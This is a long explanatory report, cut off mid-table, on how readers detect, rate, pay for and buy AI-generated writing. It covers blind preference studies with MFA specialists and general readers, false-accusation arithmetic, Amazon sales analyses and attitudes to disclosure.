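Skill at recognising AI text helps only if a reader considers that the text might be AI-generated. Suppose that a frequent user wonders about AI when reading a random one in twenty of her messages, and correctly identifies 93% of the AI messages she wonders about. She will notice fewer than 5% of all the AI messages she receives. Practice that made her recognition perfect would raise that share only to 5%, while wondering about every message would raise it to 93% with her current skill.

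The participants in the detection study knew that some of the articles were AI-generated. They earned $2 for each article they judged and got through only eight to twelve an hour. Someone reading a friend's apology for a cancelled dinner is thinking about the friend and has less reason to wonder whether AI wrote it. Colm, the copy editor, could easily spot a model's prose in a manuscript but miss it in his sister's birthday message.

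The two studies also defined frequent users differently. Zhu and Molnar counted anyone who often used AI, even if only for recipes or travel plans. Russell and colleagues selected language professionals who worked with AI text and had already passed a difficult test. Many of the heavy users who trusted Alex would probably also have done badly at telling AI-written news articles from human-written ones.

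A third possibility, that heavy users recognised the chatbot's style and didn't mind, seems unlikely. They marked Alex down almost as much as other people did when they knew about the chatbot, so their ratings should have fallen if many of them had recognised it unaided.

People can also believe that AI messages are common without suspecting the one they are reading. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which participants expected others to use AI communication tools more than they would themselves. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed, on average, that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. People can hold these beliefs and still trust Alex, since someone who has used a chatbot once may write nearly all their messages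 alone. The lower guess for close contacts also suggests that people are less suspicious of those they know well.

Some settings do make people suspicious. Molnar began the research after noticing that university teachers, who now have to police AI use as part of their job, worry about it far more than people elsewhere. He and Zhu are now testing whether people become suspicious when the stakes are high, as with grades or hiring decisions, or after a bad personal experience.

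### How many accusations would be wrong

Suspicious readers raise many false alarms even when their false positive rate is low, because humans still write most texts in many settings. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites estimates that AI wrote 10% of the abstracts published in 2024 in PubMed, a database of medical research, and more than 5% of recent Wikipedia articles.

Of 1,000 texts, 100 are then by AI and 900 by people. A reader with the frequent users' scores from the first batch would catch 93 of the AI texts and wrongly flag 3.3% of the human ones, which is 30. The reader would make 123 accusations, and 30 of them, or 24%, would be wrong. In general:

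*share of accusations that are wrong = human texts flagged ÷ (human texts flagged + AI texts caught)*

| Who judges the 1,000 texts | AI texts caught, out of 100 | Human texts flagged, out of 900 | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not write with AI | 57 | 468 | 89% |
| Selected frequent users, first batch | 93 | 30 | 24% |
| The same frequent users, later batches | 86 | 56 | 39% |
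| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97 | about 0.1 | about 0.1% |

If 10% of texts were AI-generated, accusations made at random would be wrong 90% of the time, and those from people who do not write with AI would be almost as unreliable. Even among the selected frequent users, about a quarter or more of accusations would be wrong. Their majority vote would be safer, since it produced no false alarms in 150 human articles. But that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, at which 15% of the accusations would be wrong.

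How often readers are wrong when they call a text AI-written depends heavily on how common AI text is. At the frequent users' first-batch rates, fewer than 4% of their accusations would be wrong if AI wrote half of the texts, as in the detection study, but about 41% would be wrong if it wrote 5%. A reader who can be trusted to judge a website full of AI articles can therefore be dangerous when judging a writing group whose members hardly ever use AI.

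The calculation assumes that readers judge every text, as they must in an experiment. In real life they can stay silent unless they feel sure, which should reduce false alarms if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. It appears to be a poor guide for people who do not write with AI, who rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average while guessing. These mistakes harm human authors, some of whom have already faced false accusations.

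Software would make far fewer mistakes at the rates Desai and colleagues measured. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human. If all of those were false alarms, about 4% of the texts it flagged would be human-written when AI wrote a tenth of all texts. The true error rate on new writing is harder to establish because nobody could verify who wrote the articles, and some may have been AI-generated.

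## Which text readers prefer when they do not know the author

In blind comparisons of short pieces, general readers often prefer AI-generated text to text by human writers. Readers trained in creative writing are less likely to prefer it. In one experiment, they mostly chose the human version when the AI was given only instructions, but slightly favoured the AI version when researchers had trained the model on books by the author it was imitating.

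### The same excerpts for specialists and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same judging task to 28 specialists and 516 general readers. Nearly all the specialists had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. The general readers came from Prolific, the paid panel that Raj and colleagues also used. All had college degrees, so they were better educated than the general public.

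The specialists also wrote the human excerpts. The researchers chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz, and had three specialists imitate each one in up to 450 words. Each specialist received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the scene to write. The specialists earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with a human and an AI version of the same scene.

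The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarise the events in each. For every author, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's passages. They left out the passage that the human writers had imitated so that the model couldn't repeat it. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions to make 90 more pairs.

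Three specialists and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written either excerpt. No specialist judged their own work. Readers had to choose the better-written excerpt, with no ties allowed, and explain why in two or three sentences. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets.

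| Question | How the AI was prepared | Specialists | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Instructions only | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned on the author | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions only | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned on the author | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

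When the AI was given only instructions, specialists chose the human excerpt as better written almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the AI excerpt. Fine-tuning the AI made both groups more likely to choose its writing. Specialists preferred the fine-tuned text by a narrow majority, with a margin of error from 52% to 64%, but they were much more certain that it had captured the author's style.

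An earlier version of the paper, with only 131 general readers, found no significant difference between them and specialists after fine-tuning. In the larger sample, general readers favoured the fine-tuned text by 12 points more than specialists did, a significant difference.

### From odds ratios to shares

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. In this experiment, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured AI, and one below 1 means they favoured the human writers.

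Readers chose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, not the 84% that 5.42 would imply if it meant "readers chose AI 5.42 times as often". The difference arises because Chakrabarty and colleagues entered each judgement as two rows of data, one recording whether the reader chose the AI excerpt and the other whether the reader chose the human one.

Suppose that readers choose the AI excerpt in 70 of 100 pairs. The odds for the AI rows are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. The odds for the human rows are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.44. Since readers must choose exactly one excerpt, every win for AI is also a loss for the human writer, and the odds ratio counts the same preference twice. If *p* is the share of choices that go to AI, then:

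*odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²*

Taking the square root recovers the ordinary odds, which convert to a share in the usual way:

*p = √(odds ratio) ÷ (1 + √(odds ratio))*

The square root of 5.42 is 2.33, and 2.33 ÷ 3.33 is 70%. This formula matches the paper's predicted probabilities exactly for the fine-tuned excerpts and very closely for the others, where the odds ratio is an average across three models.

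When the AI had only instructions, the specialists picked the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the AI one. The paper describes this as a six- to eight-fold preference, which is true of the odds ratios but not of how often they chose each excerpt. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same 28 specialists, reports larger majorities than the main analysis: 82.7% rather than 73% for human writing before fine-tuning, and 62% rather than 58% for AI writing afterwards.

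### How far readers agreed with one another

A majority of 70% could mean that nearly everyone leans the same way or that people differ widely from pair to pair. To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

The specialists' agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for the first set of pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The general readers' kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.26 across both tasks. If two readers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agree about 83% of the time, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agree 54% of the time. Two general readers judging the same pair were therefore not much more likely to agree than if they had chosen at random, even though most choices overall favored the AI text.

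The results also varied by author. For Cheryl Strayed, 92% of choices on quality favoured the fine-tuned AI excerpt, compared with 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee. General readers made seven-eighths of these choices, so the ranking mostly reflects their taste. The AI did worst at imitating the style of Tony Tulathimutte. Only 18% of choices on style favoured its excerpt, though 55% of choices on quality did.

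### What put the specialists off

One of the excerpts imitated a story by Junot Díaz in which a man's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. Gemini's version, written from instructions alone, was full of earnest metaphors about shattered pieces and storms within. All three specialists thought a human writer's imitation was closer to the original, and one complained that Gemini's narrator told readers what to conclude. The fine-tuned model wrote a ruder, funnier version with slang and bits of Spanish, and all three specialists preferred it to the same human imitation.

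Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for this pattern across all the excerpts with the detector Pangram, which scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). When the AI had only instructions, specialists had a 69% chance of choosing an excerpt that scored 0.1 and a 31% chance of choosing one that scored 0.9. For general readers, the chances were 44% and 56%. The style that Pangram flags as AI evidently put off the specialists, while general readers didn't mind it and may even have liked it.

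However, this is weaker evidence about style than it looks. Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the first set of AI excerpts close to 1. Comparing high scores with low ones was therefore almost the same as comparing AI excerpts with human ones, and the researchers already knew which of the two each group preferred.

Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between specialists' choices and the detector's scores. Most of what specialists disliked must have been something else, such as the heavy metaphors in the Díaz imitation or the habit of explaining every feeling. Fine-tuning removed much of this. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI excerpts written from instructions but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones. With only one flagged fine-tuned excerpt, the experiment can't show whether specialists would have tolerated a recognisable AI style in otherwise better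 prose.

### Separating the text from the label

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured both the appeal of AI text and the effect of the author label. Each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the true author.

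The published version of the study had 1,682 participants and used six stories, three by human authors and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* (an earlier preprint had 1,498 participants). Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about another 3%, so AI stories with a human label were rated highest, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also notes.

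These figures allow a rough comparison of correctly labelled stories, which a blind test can't provide. If a human story labelled as AI-written scores 100 and the two effects add together, the same story labelled as human-written would score 103, and an AI story labelled as AI-written would score 106. In this experiment, then, labelling the AI story as AI-written lowered its score, but by less than the advantage of the AI text.

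That advantage is based on only three stories of each kind. With so many readers, it is fairly certain that people preferred these three AI stories to these three human ones, but the result shows little about AI stories in general. It could have been reversed if the researchers had picked three better human stories. The effect of the label is more secure because each story appeared with both labels, so the researchers could compare responses to the same text.

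Sears and Weisberg then asked about 900 other people to read a human story and an AI story and guess the origin of each. In one experiment 39% of the answers were correct, which is below the 50% expected by chance, and in the other 52% were. Readers in the first experiment may have liked the AI story more and assumed that the better story was the human one.

Holloway reports in *News Summary*, an article for an association of self-published authors, that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI guessed where passages came from better than chance, while those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about literature did not. This is consistent with the specialists' firm preferences in the MFA experiment, because considering yourself well read is not the same as being trained, and judging which of two passages is better is a different task from guessing where one came from.

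### Fantasy readers and a newspaper quiz

A less formal test used much better-known writers. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog. ChatGPT wrote four, and Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Miles Cameron and Lawrence, who had sold around 15 million books between them, wrote one each.

Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reports that when readers guessed whether each story was by AI or a human, most were right about three stories and wrong about three, and they split evenly on two. Readers rated the AI stories higher on average, and the most popular story was by AI. One of the four authors also took the test, got four out of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

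Lawrence, who hates the result, points out that the test wasn't rigorous. These writers produce long series and had little practice with one-page stories. About 3,000 people voted on the origin of the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last one, and those who gave up may have had different tastes from those who stayed. The ChatGPT stories also took little effort. The prompt for one was little more than a request for a 350-word fantasy story about a demon, in a modern setting and a more literary style.

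In a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Because readers knew the quiz included AI writing, some may have voted for whichever passage they thought was human. If many did so and guessed wrong, the 54% would partly reflect their wrong guesses rather than their preferences.

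### Short excerpts, paid readers and older models

All of these tests used short texts. Readers can judge an author's voice from a 450-word excerpt, but not whether a plot makes sense or whether characters remember events from earlier chapters. Lawrence expected human authors to win every time if readers compared 20,000-word novellas. That was a guess about the models of 2025, and no blind test described here used texts close to that length.

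Short tests also hide repetition across texts. GPT-4o often uses the names Emily and Sarah. This wouldn't bore someone reading a single excerpt, but a regular thriller reader might notice it after a few months.

In the MFA experiment, the specialists imitated another author using 20 sample passages, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything that author had published. The result shows that AI can beat talented graduate students at imitating Han Kang, but readers were never offered her own passage, so the experiment did not test whether they would prefer the AI to her. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts, which would have given AI a small advantage if nobody did the same for the human ones.

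Paid readers may not read carefully. The general readers earned about $15 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 400-word excerpts takes more than three minutes at an ordinary speed, so that rule would catch only people who skimmed heavily. The researchers also excluded people who used AI to write their reasons or gave irrelevant ones.

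Carelessness could partly explain why general readers agreed so little. It is a poor explanation for their preference, because random choices pull the result towards 50%, and these readers chose the fine-tuned AI's text 70% of the time. Skimming could favour AI text only if that text is easier to skim. This is quite plausible, but many people also skim when they aren't being paid to read.

A more serious statistical problem is that all the readers judged the same 30 fine-tuned excerpts. The published margins of error account for one person judging many pairs but not for many people judging the same excerpt, so they are too narrow for predicting how other AI excerpts would do. The main conclusion about general readers probably still holds, because they preferred the AI excerpt on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors.

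All three models date from 2024, and their age matters most for the specialists' results. An early version of the paper argued that newer models would give the same results because AI writing had not improved over time. Lawrence's two tests suggest otherwise, though they used different stories.

Even in 2024, the specialists' preference for human writing varied by model. They chose excerpts from GPT-4o and Gemini without fine-tuning as better written only 19% of the time each, but chose Claude's 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split. Their strong preference for human writing over AI writing produced with ordinary instructions is therefore the result most likely to be out of date.

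### Better judgement or different taste

General readers and specialists disagreed most about GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, general readers chose its excerpts over the human ones 62% of the time, a higher rate than for any other model, while specialists ranked it joint last. Either the specialists saw faults that general readers missed, or the two groups wanted different things from fiction.

The specialists' agreement with one another is a good argument for the first view. Once the AI models were fine-tuned, the specialists' choices split fairly evenly between AI and human excerpts, yet three specialists who read the same pair usually chose the same excerpt. They can't have agreed by favouring one kind of author, so they must have shared some standard for the prose itself and applied it to AI and human writers alike.

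Specialists also gave more specific reasons than general readers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow. Specialists discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences worked. Two of them independently objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. Experience may make some faults visible, since a phrase such as "my heart raced" is a cliché only to someone who has read it many times.

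The specialists may have agreed because they had similar training, which would not make their judgement right. They were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly come through similar programmes. Those programmes have long taught students to "show, don't tell" and to find their own voice, and GPT-4o is bad at both. The literary critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, sees such principles as products of their time. Eighteenth-century rhetoric students might have agreed just as firmly on the opposite choices.

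The wording of the question may have widened the gap between general readers and specialists. The researchers asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and described fluency as "natural and smooth writing", so general readers who chose the smoother excerpt were following the instructions. The specialists seem to have applied stricter criteria of their own. Asking "Which of these would you rather go on reading?" might have narrowed the gap or widened it.

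A study could give general readers twenty stories by the same model and test whether their choices move towards those of the specialists. If they do, the specialists are noticing early what other readers would eventually notice. If general readers still like the stories after twenty, it would be fairer to say that their tastes differ. The existing evidence supports a middle position, in which the specialists have a consistent standard, but one that suits a literary magazine better than it suits somebody who wants an easy read.

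Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the specialists after the specialists learned that they had chosen AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the result.

A blind test shows that readers don't need to know about the author to enjoy a page. Il Foglio goes further and concludes that the wish for a real person behind a story is an aesthetic prejudice, which a blind test can't establish. Readers may still reasonably care who wrote a story, just as someone may prefer a friend's letter to a better-written one from a stranger. Lawrence accepts that the AI stories won but still refuses to read AI fiction for pleasure, because nobody took the trouble to write it.

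## What readers buy and finish

Readers rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it, but in an experiment with real money they offered just as much to finish it. On Amazon, books containing AI text sell less well than other books, though some sell in large numbers. Buyers seldom know that a book contains AI text, so those sales are poor evidence of whether they would mind it.

### Paying for the end of a story

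Abel and Johnson (2025) recruited 654 Americans through Prolific in December 2024 for *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then began a story described as representative of his writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the story in imitation of Brown. The researchers told a random half of the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half assume it was Brown.

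The story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, broke off as he started replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes (up to six) they would spend copying out text for it. They knew that the researchers would draw an amount at random, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would give up the drawn amount and read the ending. Under this rule people do best by answering honestly, because they may miss an ending they wanted if they bid too low, or give up more than it is worth to them if they bid too high.

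| | Readers who thought Brown wrote it | Readers who thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | 2.30 minutes |
| Time spent reading the first part | 162 seconds | 158 seconds |
| Remembered who said a certain line | 86% | 80% |

Chance could easily explain every difference except the last. But the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations, slightly more than the average penalty in the experiments by Raj and colleagues. Ratings fell most for authenticity and for whether the story deserved publication in a top literary journal.

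When asked whether a different author would have changed their offer, about 62% of participants said no, and 37% said they would have paid more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. This second group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it carried the ChatGPT label, but offered about as much for the ending with or without the label. The group had only about 240 people, so the margin of error on their offers is probably around four cents either way.

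Lower ratings may also have reduced offers by too little for the experiment to detect. Across the whole experiment, a quality rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should cut the average offer by only 1.3 cents. The experiment's margin of error runs from a cut of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3 cents, so the result is consistent with either a 1.3-cent cut or no cut. A loss of much more than 15% is unlikely.

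Small bids may also be an imprecise measure of how much people like a text. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people used the same method to bid for access to four anonymous language models. They had consistent preferences about style, but did not bid significantly more for text they thought was better. Abel and Johnson's participants did bid more when they rated the story more highly, which makes their bids more informative.

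A bigger limitation is that participants made their offers halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know what the professor would do. Joan was in the same position when she finished the greengage story on the bus. The experiment doesn't show how many people would start a story labelled as AI-written, or pay for a whole book of such stories. Participants also made their offers privately, and some might pay extra for human writing if their friends could see.

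Johnson told The Bowdoin Orient (2026) that the result was troubling because the market helps determine what gets written and which work earns money. That makes real sales the next thing to examine.

### Inferring use from Amazon ratings

Amazon sells more than two-thirds of the world's e-books, but there is no complete public record of how many copies each one sells. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used the number of customer ratings as a substitute. They sampled 331,360 titles to represent the roughly ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. For 48,193 of those titles, they ran a 1,000-word preview through the AI detector Pangram and counted the book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text. Pangram classified nearly all the previews as either entirely human or entirely AI.

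AI books were close to 0% of new titles until the end of 2022. Their share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025, and averaged 53% for 2025 as a whole. Amazon's own totals provide a rough check on Pangram's detector. New releases rose from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025. If AI books accounted for all of that growth, they would have made up 58% of 2025 releases, not far from the 53% Pangram found.

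Reimers and Waldfogel tested how well ratings reflect sales by comparing the two for older e-books, using another company's sales estimates for 2017 to 2022. The correlation between the logarithms of the two numbers was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. These correlations are strong enough for comparing averages over thousands of books, but not for judging a single title.

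Older books have also had longer to collect ratings. The researchers recorded each book's ratings in February and April 2026, calculated how quickly ratings grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. For example, if one-year-old books typically doubled their ratings by the six-year mark, one with 20 ratings would count as having 40. Most of the total for books released in late 2025 is a projection.

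AI books drew about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books released in the same category and month. They also averaged 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46. The AI books had worse sales ranks too, which suggests that the lower number of ratings wasn't just due to readers being less inclined to leave them. The gap in ratings narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

Most of the gap comes from which authors use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight smaller categories and found that more than 40% of the recent books by authors who had published nothing in those categories before 2023 contained AI-generated text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful used AI more.

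Comparing books by the same author removes these differences. In 2025, an author's AI books drew about 29% fewer ratings than the same author's other books, whereas AI books in these categories drew 78% fewer than human-written books overall. The prose could explain the 29% gap, but an author who saves time by using AI may also spend less time on the plot, the cover or the publicity.

### How much readers gained

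Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it by using a model to infer how much readers value each book from how widely they use it. They then removed the AI books and calculated the surplus again.

The AI books added 0.4% to the surplus from new releases in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Depending on how readily readers are assumed to swap one book for another, the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 3.2% to 9.8%. (NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives gains of roughly 5% and 10%, but it summarises an earlier version of the research that made a different comparison.)

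A 7% gain is small given that AI books made up more than half of all new titles. Most AI books had hardly any readers, and most that did well were moderately successful. In categories where releases grew fastest, new books ranked below the 200 most used each month were used more than before, but the top 200 were not.

The model cannot show a loss, because every additional book adds some surplus. It leaves out the time people waste sorting through bad books. It also counts as satisfied customers people who would have refused a book if they had known about the AI.

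### Sales of 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied fewer books but had the full texts and daily sales. Their sample contained 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the sales data. The researchers ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its passages. None of the novels carried a disclosure of AI use.

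Novels with substantial AI text made up 20.0% of titles but only 12.1% of copies sold, counting preorders and roughly the first three months on sale. The other novels made up 80.0% of titles and 87.9% of copies. Dividing each group's share of sales by its share of titles allows a comparison of the average book in each:

*relative sales per title = (12.1 ÷ 20.0) ÷ (87.9 ÷ 80.0) ≈ 0.55*

On average, novels with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as other novels. They earned 11.3% of revenue, so readers paid about 7% less per copy for them. Low prices were therefore probably not their main attraction.

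The researchers also report the shares at other cut-offs. The differences between successive shares give separate figures for books with different amounts of AI text.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Copies per title, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 75.1% | 83.9% | 1.00 |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.73 |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.75 |
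| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.47 |

The novels that were mostly AI text sold the least, probably because readers tried the opening pages and disliked them, or never came across the books. Few people can have avoided them on principle, since no label identified them.

Sales vary enormously around the averages. The best-selling novel with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* mentions a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon, some of which have never sold a copy.

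### Bestseller ranks and subscriptions

Novels with substantial AI text have become much more common near the top of the market. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues listed the 25 best-ranked novels in each genre of their sample for each quarter. Among novels new to these lists, the share with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing to 31% over the period. Novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI novels were rarest and about 63% where they were most common.

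Subscriptions may be part of the reason. Kindle Unlimited lets Amazon customers borrow as many participating books as they like for a monthly fee, so subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. Novels with no AI text outsold those with substantial AI text everywhere, but their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books were on Kindle Unlimited. This fits the idea that people are less choosy about books they don't have to buy individually. But the comparison covers only a few genres, which differ in other ways, and the sales data do not separate borrowed books from purchased ones.

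Competition from AI books may also hurt authors who don't use AI. The number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by about 54%. This drop is hard to interpret because the data include only novels released since 2023. The first quarter therefore contained only new releases, while later quarters also contained older novels whose sales had already peaked.

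Comparing what each novel earned in its first three months is fairer. Over that period, later novels earned less than earlier ones, even when they contained no AI text. Earnings per novel fell most in the genres where AI had spread furthest, though this is only a correlation. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors active before 2023 have since published more, and take this as evidence that AI has not displaced those authors. Both findings could be true if authors are publishing more books and earning less from each.

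### Why low sales may not mean objection

Amazon requires self-published authors to tell it when AI generated their text, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*. The rule applies even if the author edited the text heavily, but not if AI only assisted with the author's own writing. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that Amazon does not pass this information on to shoppers. In a review of a book by the man with 445 titles, one customer complained that Amazon should at least have told buyers about the AI.

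Without a label, readers who object to AI can't reliably avoid it, so buying an AI book does not show that the reader accepts AI writing. Low sales do not necessarily mean that readers reject it, since an inexperienced author with no following would probably sell few copies of a book written without AI. Holloway, in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, suggests that AI novels may sell less partly because readers are loyal to established authors.

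A book's sales, good or poor, can also partly reflect how prominently Amazon's rankings place it, because people mostly buy what they are shown. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that AI books now fill so many search results and lists of related titles that a little-known human author may not appear there.

Dibia's sample of bestsellers includes books that Amazon reviewers accused of being AI-written. These books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The most-accused book averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews alleged AI authorship. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would leave out any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion of AI.

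Sales after a public accusation don't reliably show whether readers will buy AI-generated writing. Publishers sometimes withdraw the book, as Hachette did with the horror novel *Shy Girl*, and readers may not believe the accusation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) describes the reaction when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged a large part of a bestselling fantasy novel. The author denied using AI, and the magazine acknowledged that it had no definitive proof. Readers on TikTok defended the novel, and one urged others to buy it. Some defenders opposed AI in creative work but distrusted the detector, so if they bought the book, it was because they believed the author.

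Detector errors also affect the sales comparisons. Pangram's developers report that it wrongly flags only 0.04% of human texts, and a human-written novel is very unlikely to have a quarter of its passages flagged by accident. Missed AI text is a more serious problem, because Pangram hardly ever recognised excerpts from models trained on a particular author's books. If skilled authors produce AI novels that sell well and escape detection, the researchers will have counted those sales as human, and 0.55 would then overstate the true sales gap. Reimers and Waldfogel could also have missed AI text that came after the first 1,000 words.

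AI labels might not change sales much, even if readers dislike them. In blind tests, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers often preferred AI excerpts, but they say it is unknown whether that preference would hold if readers knew which excerpts were AI-generated. They add that people may still choose a book they know is AI-generated if it is cheap enough.

Amazon could measure how many buyers object to AI use strongly enough to choose something else. It would show authors' disclosures to a random half of its shoppers and compare sales between the two halves. Amazon also counts the pages that Kindle Unlimited subscribers read, so it could see whether those who knew about the AI were less likely to finish a book. Neither of the large sales studies had data on how many readers finished the books.

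## What communities and interviews show about the reasons

Polls and experiments show how many readers mind AI writing, but rarely why. When readers explain in their own words, they complain about being misled, about authors who made no effort, and about finding that there is no person behind the text. Labeling AI writing would address only some of these complaints, and some online communities with many early adopters do more than ask for labels.

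The reasons people give for their reactions are not always the real causes. In the Japanese experiment by Nakano and colleagues, readers complained of a mechanical style after the researchers had highlighted sentences at random. But the reasons people give show which arguments they find convincing, and those arguments shape the rules communities write.

### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

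Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 US adults to imagine either reading or writing a text produced with help from AI. Each person saw one scenario, involving a school application, a cover letter, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog post. Nothing in the scenario banned AI. It also described four aspects of how the writer had used it, each set to high or low:

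- **Replaceability:** whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI.
- **Effort:** whether the writer still spent a lot of time on the text.
- **Intentionality:** whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, or let the AI take the lead.
- **Directness:** whether the writer pasted in much of the AI's text almost unchanged, or used it only for reference.

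Participants said whether disclosure was necessary, yes or no, and then explained their answer.

Readers' views on whether disclosure was necessary depended most on intentionality and directness. The odds that a reader called it necessary were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had pasted in AI text, and about 70% lower when the writer had steered the AI. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference. The margin of error for purpose is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds, though, so readers may still consider disclosure more necessary for some kinds of text than others.

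On replaceability, Fang and colleagues report that people saw more need for disclosure when the writer could not have managed without AI. The direction of this effect is in doubt because their appendix labels the high and low versions of replaceability the opposite way round from the main text.

Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. That figure applies when all four factors are low, so the AI has taken the lead. The gap almost disappears when the writer steers the AI. Suppose that 70% of readers want disclosure when the AI leads. The published results then imply the other three shares in this table:

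| | Readers who call disclosure necessary | Writers who call disclosure necessary |
|---|---|---|
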